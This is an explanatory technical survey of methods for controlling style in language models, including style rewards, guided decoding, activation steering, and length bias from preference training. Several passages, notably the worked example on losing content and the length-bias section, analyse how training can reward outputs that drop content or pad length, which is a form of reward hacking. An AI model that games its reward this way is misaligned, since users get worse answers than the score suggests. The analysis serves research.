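Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect. Anyone who knows the Flesch–Kincaid formula can predict that it will reward "synchronise" over "sync", and can check the calculation by hand. A classifier's mistakes are harder to predict, so developers usually have to find them in the model's outputs. Classifiers can also need a lot of compute. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (de Langis, Koo and Kang, 2024) uses classifiers built on a language model with 7 billion parameters.

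A classifier usually measures formality better than a rule does, as Pavlick and Tetreault found when they compared their classifier with the Flesch–Kincaid grade. A rule's main advantage here is that it saves the cost of labelling. Rules seem best suited to requirements that can be stated exactly, such as a fixed last line.

### Asking for a degree of style

A reward that always rises with formality trains the model to be as formal as possible. Training it to write moderately formal emails requires a reward that peaks at the chosen level of formality.

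Jain and colleagues defined the level relative to the input. They labelled a pair level 1 if the output's readability score was up to 5% higher than the input's, level 2 if it was 5–10% higher, and level 3 if it was more than 10% higher. The model learned from these labels to produce the requested level. A relative level is useful for requests like "make this a bit more formal", but the same request gives different results for a text message and a contract.

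Gu and colleagues used an absolute target. Their reward is a bell curve centred on the requested score:

reward = exp(−(score − target)² / 2σ²)

The reward is 1 when the output's score equals the target and falls as the score moves away in either direction. σ sets how quickly it falls. Their score was Flesch Reading Ease, which runs roughly from 0 for very hard text to 100 for very easy text. Suppose the target is 50, the middle of their high-school range, and σ is 10. A text that scores 60 gets a reward of 0.61, one that scores 70 gets 0.14, and one that scores 90 gets 0.0003.

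Far from the target the curve is almost flat, so a model that writes only very easy text would get nearly the same reward for every attempt and learn little. A larger σ would help, but it would also make near misses cheaper. Gu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fine-tuning the model first, on rewrites that GPT-4o-mini had produced for each level. Reinforcement learning then used the total

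reward = 0.5 × closeness to the target + 0.3 × word-list reward + 0.2 × similarity to the original

They tested four reading levels on news summaries. The table gives the average distance from the middle of the target range and the word overlap with the original (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 100).

| Method | Distance from target | Overlap with original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt | 15.44 | 59.31 |
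| Fine-tuning only | 8.81 | 60.54 |
| With closeness and similarity rewards | 6.39 | 59.02 |
| With word-list and similarity rewards | 5.55 | 56.97 |
| With all three rewards | 5.86 | 58.30 |

Reinforcement learning cut the remaining distance by about a third. Surprisingly, the word-list reward did better than the reward that measured the distance directly. It also reduced the overlap most, but a lower overlap can just mean that the model replaced more words, which a change of style requires.

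The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence of how well prompting works, because the prompt specified only the level. When Gu and colleagues used the same model to create training data, they also gave it the target score and advice about vocabulary and sentence length.

Reinforcement learning with all three rewards made little difference on restaurant reviews, where the target was a star rating. The average error was 0.223 stars after fine-tuning and 0.219 after reinforcement learning.

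Gu and colleagues didn't test formality, and applying their curve to it would require a suitable score. If the score is a classifier's probability, a target of 0.6 would favor text whose classification is uncertain, which might be moderately formal or might mix legal phrases with slang. A score trained on people's ratings, such as Pavlick and Tetreault's, would fit better because its middle values are meant to represent intermediate formality.

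Another problem is that their content reward can be high even when the output omits parts of the original. For each word of the output, the program finds the most similar word in the original, and then it averages these similarities. The clothing shop's "You can return it within thirty days" could score close to 1 against the full answer, even though it leaves out two conditions. The ROUGE-L figures in the table have the same problem, because Gu and colleagues divide the overlap by the length of the output. Word mover's distance is stricter about omissions because it accounts for the words of both texts.

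A model trained this way can also change the meaning of a text. One review advised customers to order the pitcher of beer because it was a great deal. The college-level version says "it is imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager", which is harder to read but also recommends a more specific drink more strongly.

### Combining several styles

Developers may want text that is both formal and positive, or informal and negative. The simplest reward adds the scores from a formality classifier and a sentiment classifier, but a model can then raise the total by improving only the easier style.

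De Langis and colleagues used dynamic weighting, which gives more weight to the style that a text lacks. The training program calculates how strongly each classifier's loss would change if its output changed. For a two-class classifier, this is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target style. The program then divides each result by the total over all the classifiers, so that the weights add up to one.

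Suppose one text gets 0.9 for formality and 0.2 for negativity, and another gets 0.55 for both. With equal weights, both texts score 0.55. With dynamic weights, the first text's formality has a weight of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and its negativity has a weight of about 0.89. Its score falls to 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 0.28, while the balanced text still scores 0.55.

The paper also includes a second version of the formula that multiplies the weight by 1 − p instead of by the score. That version would reward a text less the more closely it matched the target style, which seems inconsistent with the method's stated aim.

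De Langis and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to continue the first four words of tweets, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They compared five ways to combine the scores for negative and informal text:

| Reward | Outputs with both styles | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of probabilities | 38.5% | 77 |
| Sum of calibrated scores | 19.0% | 73 |
| Sum of raw classifier outputs | 52.7% | 99 |
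| +1 or −1 for each style | 56.8% | 32 |
| Dynamic weighting | 60.3% | 31 |

Dynamic weighting did best, with the crude +1 or −1 reward a close second. The two were roughly tied for negative and formal text, where the crude reward scored about 10 points higher on formality and dynamic weighting about 8 points higher on negativity. Human raters preferred dynamic weighting to the raw outputs for both style and naturalness, but de Langis and colleagues didn't ask them to compare it with the crude reward.

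The next table gives the share of outputs with both styles before and after training with dynamic weighting. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the factor by which the odds of an output having both styles increased.

| Target styles | Before | After | Increase in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive and formal | 35.0% | 70.3% | 4.4 times |
| Positive and informal | 23.9% | 46.0% | 2.7 times |
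| Negative and informal | 34.1% | 60.3% | 2.9 times |
| Negative and formal | 7.0% | 37.5% | 8.0 times |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that rare combinations are harder to learn, because negative and formal text was the rarest combination both before and after training. But training increased the odds of negative and formal text more than those of any other combination, so its low final share seems to mostly reflect its low starting point. This is expected with a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's probabilities close to the original model's. The strength of the penalty could differ between runs, so the increases in odds aren't precisely comparable.

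Adding a third style sometimes worked. A model trained to be positive, formal and ironic was positive in 85% of its outputs, formal in 78% and ironic in 67%. A model trained to be negative, informal and toxic was toxic in only 19% of its outputs. These figures come from the classifiers that supplied the rewards, and the irony classifier was one of the weaker ones, with an F1 score of 0.78.

None of these rewards scored content, so only the KL penalty discouraged changes to it. De Langis and colleagues noticed that training for style could also alter the factual claims in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

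### Writing like a particular author

A reward can score a more specific style than formality, such as that of a single author. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories in the style of Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Thomas Hardy and Charles Dickens, one version per author.

The researchers first needed a score for authorial style. They trained a model on 978 public-domain books by 489 authors from Project Gutenberg to tell whether two passages had the same author. To prevent it from relying on topic, they compared only books on the same subject. They also had a language model rewrite parts of some passages to create examples with intermediate similarity. Training changed the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68 for passages by the same author, and from 0.66 to 0.27 for passages by different authors.

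They then used GRPO, in the Dr. GRPO variant, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model wrote 16 stories for each prompt, and each story received

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

The style score measures how similar the story is to a passage from the target author's book. The content score is a language model's rating of the story's coherence, characters and readability, so it measures quality rather than how well the story preserves an original text. The completeness score depends on the last line and whether the length is acceptable.

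The final style scores were 0.98 for Austen, 0.96 for Twain, 0.82 for Hardy and 0.81 for Dickens. GPT-oss-120B, which is about fifteen times larger but did not have this training, scored between 0.37 and 0.66. Liu and colleagues think that mixed language explains the lower scores for Dickens and Hardy, because their model rarely reproduced the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* or the dialect in *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*.

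Liu and colleagues set a score of 1 at the 75th percentile for pairs of real passages by the same author, so three quarters of these genuine pairs score below 1. The average of 0.98 for the generated stories therefore looks odd, because it means that they typically matched Austen's text more closely than most genuine pairs matched each other. Part of the reason may be that the genuine pairs came from different books, while a story could match the vocabulary of the one book it imitated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, built from a semantic search model, may still respond to shared words and topics.

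The comparison with GPT-oss-120B is also biased towards the trained model, because the same judge scored the results and supplied most of the reward during training. Ratings from readers who know the authors would be better evidence that the style is right.

### When losing content raises the reward

A weighted sum lets a gain in one score pay for a loss in another. To see what this can do, suppose a developer uses the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 weights to make the clothing shop's answer about returns more formal, with the content score now measuring how much of the original answer survives. The model writes two outputs:

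- "Customers may return items within thirty days of purchase." This gets 0.9 for style but only 0.3 for content, because it omits two of the three conditions.
- "You can return it within thirty days if it is unworn and you have the receipt." This gets 0.6 for style and 0.8 for content.

Both are complete, so both get 1 for completeness. The totals are

first output: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

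second output: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70

The output that lost most of the content receives the higher reward, because its extra 0.3 in style adds 0.18 while its missing 0.5 in content subtracts only 0.15.

If these were the only two outputs in a GRPO group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn even this gap of 0.03 into advantages of +1 and −1. Without the division, the advantages would be only +0.015 and −0.015.

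A weak KL penalty also magnifies the effect of the gap. Liu and colleagues chose a β of 0.0005 because lower values gave higher rewards and smoother training in their tests. At that value, a gap of 0.03 would in theory multiply the odds of the first output against the second by e⁶⁰. Training stops long before that point, but it still pushes the model toward the first output.

The systems in this table differ in how much they value content:

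| System | Style weight | Content weight | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 for fluency |
| Gong and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 for fluency |
| Lai and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.2 | None |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 for fluency |
| Gu and colleagues | 0.8, in two parts | 0.2 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.3 (story quality) | 0.1 for completeness |

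Every system except the one from Jain and colleagues gives style at least twice the weight of content. These ratios are only a rough guide because the scores have different ranges. Developers could check the real balance by measuring how much each weighted score varies among outputs for the same prompt. If the content score hardly varies, it has little influence on training, whatever its weight.

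One fix is to increase the content weight. With style and content both weighted at 0.45, the first shop answer scores 0.64 and the second 0.73. But a high content weight also rewards the model for copying the original unchanged, since a copy preserves all the content.

Another fix is to multiply the scores, so that a high style score can't make up for a very low content score. The products are 0.27 for the first answer and 0.48 for the second. The harmonic mean also stays low if either score is low, and gives 0.45 and 0.69. Lai and colleagues evaluated their finished models with the harmonic mean of style accuracy and BLEU, and Gong and colleagues evaluated theirs with half the harmonic mean of their style and content scores. Both trained their models with weighted sums, so the training could favour outputs that would rank lower in their own evaluations.

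No way of combining the scores helps if the content score doesn't reflect missing content. Suppose the developer checks only whether each word of the output has a match in the original. The first shop answer might then get 0.95 for content instead of 0.3, because everything it states is in the original. It would beat the second answer under the weighted sum, the product and the harmonic mean.

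## Setting style without retraining: prompts, guided decoding and activation steering

Prompting, guided decoding and activation steering control style while the model is writing. Unlike training with a style reward, they don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Prompting adds an instruction to the text the model reads, guided decoding changes the probabilities of possible next tokens, and activation steering changes the model's internal state. Developers can switch any of them on for one answer and off for the next.

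### Instructions in the prompt

An application usually puts its style instruction in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. In its later training, the model learned to follow instructions, so it gives formal words a higher probability after "Write formally".

A vague instruction leaves the model to decide what the style means. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for developers, warns that labels like "friendly" are ambiguous and recommends describing specific choices, such as when to acknowledge a problem and whether to add a sign-off. For short answers, it recommends listing what the model must keep and what it should cut first. The clothing shop could write "Answer in one sentence and include all three conditions". With only "Be concise", the model might answer "You can return it within thirty days" and omit the other two conditions.

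The right instruction also depends on the model's default style. GPT-5.6 is more concise than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI warns that an old "Be concise" instruction can now make answers too short. GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed answers with lists and tables, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* provides a sample prompt that asks for paragraphs. Another lists phrases to avoid, including "delve" and "it's worth noting". For progress updates, however, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that examples of the wanted style tend to work better than instructions about what not to do. Neither company gives measurements for this advice, so developers have to test it on their own tasks.

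### Style settings in products

Developers using OpenAI's API can set verbosity to low, medium or high. OpenAI says this influences the level of detail but sets no hard limit. A separate token cap does set one, but it cuts the answer off instead of making the model write a shorter one. No setting enforces a minimum length, and models often miss a word count requested in the prompt. Anthropic's effort setting controls how much Claude thinks, but lowering it doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer. Anthropic recommends a short instruction to be concise instead.

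ChatGPT users can choose a personality, such as Professional, Friendly, Efficient or Cynical. They can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. OpenAI notes that the choice of personality doesn't control the style of emails or code the user asks for. Developers can get a similar effect by writing a personality into the system prompt, as OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* suggests.

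Even these settings can affect content. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the warmth setting with two answers to a request for job interview tips. Only the less warm answer mentions researching the company and confirming logistics. An instruction to be warm can also make answers less accurate.

According to *Styles are moving to skills*, Anthropic is removing most of Claude's ready-made styles (Formal, Concise and Explanatory) and turning styles that users wrote themselves into skills, which are saved instructions that users can enable.

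### How precisely a prompt can set formality

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, to test whether prompts can produce any chosen level of formality. They borrowed two definitions from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. A level is reachable from a given conversation if some allowed input makes the model produce it. A model is controllable over a set of levels if it can reach all of them from every starting conversation. In practice, they accepted outputs within 0.1 of a level and required success from only 90% of starting conversations.

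One study sampled inputs to estimate which formality levels a model can reach. Suppose the formality scale has 10 bins, and a bin counts as reachable if at least 5% of inputs produce an output in it. The chance that *m* random inputs all miss a given reachable bin is at most 0.95^*m*, so the chance of missing any reachable bin is at most 10 × 0.95^*m*. This bound falls below 5% at 104 inputs. It doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to models whose weights are secret.

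In the formality task, the model received a prompt for a story with a formality score chosen at random between 0 and 1. A classifier scored the story, and the next message included the requested score, the actual score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The model had five turns to match the requested score.

Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Without examples in the prompt, none was fully controllable after five turns, and all tended toward formal language. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target, which limited how much feedback helped. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with five examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples.

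Larger Qwen models were more controllable, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality level by about 0.25 on average. Choosing levels at random would give an average error of 0.33. The model's outputs followed the requests to some extent, but its average error was no better than the 0.25 it would get by always writing at a formality of 0.5.

The task may make prompting look worse than it is, because "formality 0.3" is defined only on the classifier's scale, which the model has never seen. Examples may help partly by revealing that scale. A model could fail this test and still respond well to "write formally".

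In many languages, a translator must choose between formal and informal words for "you", such as "vous" and "tu" in French. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had Gemma-3-27B translate English sentences into eight languages with different prompts, and checked whether the translations used the intended level of formality. Choosing at random would match it 50% of the time.

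| Prompt | Correct register |
| --- | --- |
| Names the register | 95.0% |
| Names the register, audience and subject area | 88.4% |
| Describes only the social situation | 93.1% |

The middle figure is the average across the eight languages. The extra details lowered accuracy, possibly because some suggested a different register from the one the prompt named.

The 93.1% is somewhat inflated, because Merx and colleagues changed one of the situations after seeing the first results. They had expected a public forum between strangers to produce formal translations, but only 7.4% of the German and 2.1% of the Spanish translations were formal, against 89.8% of the Hindi ones, so they replaced the forum with a professional conference. They explain, plausibly, that German and Spanish speakers usually address strangers online informally, so the model was probably right and the expected answer wrong.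 The scoring also skips any translation without one of the benchmark's marked words. In the first version of the situation test, it counted only 39% of the Japanese translations and 81% of the Dutch ones.

Describing the situation works only if the model has learned which style suits that situation. In another experiment, a judge model rated how well translations suited their audience. A description of the situation gave 86% of the benefit of the full instruction in Indonesian, but only 42% in Javanese, for which models have less training data. Direct advice such as "use casual language" gave 79% in Javanese.

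The two studies suggest that prompting works well for choosing between two registers but poorly for producing a specific level on a numerical scale. Model size probably matters too, since the translation model had 27 billion parameters and the largest model in the formality task had 14 billion.

### Guided decoding

Guided decoding uses a style classifier to adjust the model's probabilities before it chooses each token. The adjustment follows from Bayes's rule:

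p(token | text so far, formal) ∝ p(token | text so far) × p(formal | text so far + token)

The first factor comes from the language model. The second comes from a classifier, which estimates how likely the finished text is to be formal if this token comes next. Suppose the clothing shop's model is about to begin its answer about returns, and its only options are "Sure", "You" and "Customers":

| First word | Model's probability | Chance of a formal answer | Product | New probability |
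| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| You | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 34% |
| Customers | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 51% |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. "Customers" goes from the least likely word to the most likely. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Developers can strengthen the effect by raising the classifier's probabilities to a power. Squaring them here would raise the probability of "Customers" to 75%.

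*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPLM, an early system that used a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's internal state before each token, rather than multiplying probabilities. This was slow because every token required several extra passes through the model.

Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021) multiplied the language model's probability for each possible next token by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the complete text would have the desired style. Ordinary style classifiers learn from complete texts and can misjudge fragments, so Yang and Klein trained theirs on unfinished texts, each labeled with the style of the complete text. In one test, they made translations of informal Spanish more formal. To save time, FUDGE scored only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, but a 300-token answer would still need 60,000 scores.

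If the classifier is exactly right about every unfinished text, guided decoding has the same target as reward training. The probability of each complete text is then proportional to its old probability times p(formal), which is also the formula for the best model under a KL penalty when β is 1 and the reward is log p(formal). Guided decoding therefore also magnifies the classifier's mistakes, and raising the classifier's probabilities to a higher power makes this worse, much as a smaller β does.

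Guided decoding also requires access to the next-token probabilities. Developers who run an open-weight model have this access. In its guide, however, OpenAI tells developers to remove the options that return probabilities when GPT-6 models use reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Developers using Astra can still generate several complete answers and keep the one a classifier scores highest.

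### Activation steering

As a model processes a token, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to this internal state:

new state = old state + α × direction

If the state were (3, −1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), an α of 5 would change the state to (6, 3). Real states have thousands of numbers. The difficult part is finding a direction that changes the style and little else.

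Kialy and colleagues looked for one in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks the internal state down into features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 131,072 features, and they found the useful ones as follows:

1. They collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian with words that can be either slang or literal, such as "fire" in "That movie was straight fire" and in a sentence about a fire in London.
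2. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on the slang uses than on the literal ones. One feature was active on 59.9% of the English slang tokens and 7.8% of the literal ones.
3. They took the top 100 features for each language and kept the ones on all three lists.

Ten features in layer 20 were on all three lists. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven, so ten is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They averaged the directions of the ten features and added the result at every generated token. A positive α made the text less formal, and a negative α more formal.

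The model then completed 20 sentence openings in nine languages, with α between −150 and 100, and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In the six languages that were not used to find the features, average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the least formal. Random directions had almost no effect in English or German, which suggests that the formality direction is related to register.

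To check the judge, one fluent speaker of each of four languages rated 30 completions. The table shows the judge's agreement with each speaker, the agreement between human raters where Kialy and colleagues measured it, and the correlation between α and the judge's ratings.

| Language | Judge and human | Human and human | α and formality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.803 | Not measured | −0.458 |
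| English | 0.768 | 0.814 | −0.506 |
| Hebrew | 0.474 | 0.615 | −0.398 |
| Russian | 0.368 | Not measured | −0.505 |

The judge agreed with the English speaker almost as well as two people agreed with each other, but its agreement in Russian was weak. With only 30 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the Russian figure runs from about 0.01 to 0.64. Random errors by the judge would normally weaken the correlation with α, so they are unlikely to have produced the steering effect. No human rated the Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic texts, so the results for those languages depend entirely on the judge.

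The control is also imprecise. A correlation of −0.5 means α accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in formality between completions. Much of the rest presumably comes from the sentence openings, some of which were already slang. A developer could use α to make text more casual on average, but not to guarantee the formality of a particular answer.

Steering also had side effects. About 10% of the completions switched to another language, usually English, and this happened more often when α was positive. When α exceeded 100, the text's perplexity rose sharply, meaning the model would have given the text a very low probability. The direction may also change more than register. Its two strongest features promote words such as "awesome" and "coolest", so text steered towards informality could also become more enthusiastic. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that their slang and literal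 examples can differ in meaning and emotion as well as in register.

### Comparison with reward training

The table compares the three methods to training on a style reward. The evidence comes from different models, tasks and scorers, so it doesn't show which method is most precise.

| Method | Set-up | Cost per answer | Precision | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Write and test an instruction | A few extra input tokens | Good for two registers, poor for a numerical level | Lost content, failures in small models |
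| Guided decoding | Train a classifier for unfinished texts | Many classifier scores per token | Adjustable, but limited by the classifier | Favours the classifier's mistakes |
| Activation steering | Find a direction in an open model | One addition per token | Shifts the average, with wide variation | Language switches, unlikely text at high strength |
| Reward training | Build a scorer and run training | None | Can aim at a level, if the scorer measures it | Lost content, reward hacking |

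Prompting is the cheapest method to try and the easiest to undo. Its cost grows with use, since a 100-token instruction adds 100 million input tokens over a million requests, although providers often charge less for repeated text. Reward training costs far more at the start but adds no cost per request. Reward training makes most sense for a style that nearly every answer needs, or for a model that doesn't follow the instruction well.

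Style instructions can make small models less reliable. When Merx and colleagues gave them to Gemma-3-4B, the share of Javanese translations that failed completely rose from 7.0% to 45.5%, mostly because the model wrote in the wrong language or didn't translate at all. They cut failures to 4.0% without using a reward, by fine-tuning the model on thousands of translations that Gemma-3-27B had produced with instructions. Developers who can get the right style from a large model with a prompt may be able to train a smaller one on its outputs.

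Prompting also leaves the style score more useful as a check than guided decoding or reward training does, because a model told to "write formally" isn't selecting text to raise that score. Developers who try hundreds of prompts and keep the highest-scoring one lose some of this advantage, so they should check that prompt's outputs with human readers or a different scorer.

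## Why training on preferences makes answers longer

Language models usually write longer answers after training on people's preferences, even when nobody wants longer answers. This happens because raters choose the longer answer slightly more often, the reward model learns this pattern, and reinforcement learning amplifies it.

### How a slight preference grows

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs.

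Wang and colleagues suggest that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and treat length as a sign of thoroughness. Experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. Participants read a language model's answer with an explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Raters compare two answers rather than judging one, but a rater who can't check the answers is in a similar position.

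Suppose a reward model can only see which of two answers is longer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, matching raters who choose the longer one 58% of the time requires giving it ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32, more reward. If the language model was equally likely to write either answer before training, the KL formula gives these shares for the longer one:

| β | Share of longer answers after training |
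| --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

With β at 1, the model would write the longer answer exactly as often as the raters chose it. Developers normally use a much smaller β, so a preference that raters showed in a modest majority of comparisons can affect nearly every answer.

### How much of the improvement was length

Several earlier papers had reported that answers grew longer during this kind of training, but they mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. The table describes their three datasets and gives the models' average answer length in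 tokens before and after PPO.

| Dataset | Content | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Length before | Length after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 19,600 comparisons of answers to general questions | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations | Automatic | 63.1% | 59 | 94 |

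In RLCD, a language model wrote the worse answers after an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and no person chose the preferred ones. The longer answer was still the preferred one more often than in the other two datasets, so raters' habits can't be the only reason preferred answers tend to be longer.

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length bands and compared the average rewards within each band. If training only makes long answers more common, the average reward within each band stays the same while the overall average rises. This is almost what happened on WebGPT, where the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands. The next table gives the share of the gain that remained within the bands, for the standard KL penalty and for one three times as strong.

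| KL penalty | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (β = 0.04) | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Stronger (β = 0.12) | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2% is imprecise because few WebGPT answers were as long before PPO as after it, leaving little to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore added the stronger penalty, and the resulting 15% is probably more reliable. Either way, most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD came with longer answers. Length mattered less on Stack, possibly because the answers were already close to the 256-token limit.

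Other results suggest that the preference data, rather than PPO, makes answers longer. Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and WebGPT answers still grew from 100 to 164 tokens. When they instead trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, longer answers tended to get lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO didn't lengthen the answers. This makes sense because a short refusal is often harmless.

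In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) independently found a strong correlation between length and reward. They scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons.

### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

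L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer of 100 or 212 tokens gets 0.64.

OpenAI models that imitated human annotators compared the results. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the model before PPO, with the average length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
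| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that scores answers by length alone.

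The simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the two methods in the bottom rows produced longer answers than training on the length-only reward with a KL penalty, but won less often.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the answers useful. The formula gives the same reward to 156 repetitions of one word as to a useful answer of 156 tokens, but the KL term heavily penalizes the repetitions. The model can avoid most of the penalty by writing the kind of longer answer that the starting model was already likely to produce, which usually means adding description. On this explanation, the formula led the model to write more, while the quality came from the starting model. This remains a hypothesis, and removing the penalty made almost no difference on Stack.

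### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tested seven ways to limit length. Four of them changed PPO:

- Rescaling subtracted a running average from the reward and divided by a running standard deviation.
- A stronger KL penalty tripled β.
- A length penalty deducted reward as answers grew.
- Omission replaced answers above a length limit with other answers from the same batch.

The other three changed the reward model's training data:

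- Balancing removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length.
- Mismatching added pairs in which the worse answer belonged to a different prompt.
- Filtering kept about half the pairs, selected by how confidently a first reward model had judged them.

The table shows the average answer length and the win rate against standard PPO. A win rate below 50% means the answers were worse than standard PPO's. A dash marks a combination with no result, usually because training failed to raise the reward.

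| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No PPO at all | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Rescaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Omission | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balancing | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatching | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
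| Filtering | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No change worked on all three datasets. The changes to PPO always left answers longer than before training, and they lowered the model's reward. Some were still worthwhile. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 while the win rate fell only to 49%, so the extra hundred tokens had almost no effect on the simulated annotators' preferences.

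The best result came from balancing on Stack, where answers became shorter than before PPO and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward was still 0.62 after balancing, compared with 0.67 before.

To understand why the bias was so persistent, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model predicted the preferred answer in each training pair. Its predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most pairs. The preferred answer was mostly the longer one in pairs the model predicted confidently and correctly, and mostly the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong.

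This also helps explain how such a small skew in the data can dominate the reward. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time, and the reward model was right only 61.5% of the time. Since it had learned little else, length explained much of the variation in its scores. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72.

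### Whether longer answers deserve higher scores

A longer answer can be better because it contains more useful information. When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, WebGPT's model before PPO chose paper cups and plastic cups without explanation. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and discussed every option. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model originally gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a long paragraph that listed several causes and then concluded that it is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

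Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges favor long answers mainly for the information they contain. They had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts under various instructions, then compare the results with its ordinary answers. Detailed answers did better than ordinary ones, and concise answers did worse. But pasting the same answer three times or padding it with broad, unrelated details brought the win rate below 50%.

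These results show that GPT-4 didn't reward every kind of extra length. They are weaker evidence that it rewarded useful information, because Hu and colleagues measured information by how unpredictable the text was, and unpredictable text isn't necessarily useful. They also don't show what human raters would choose.

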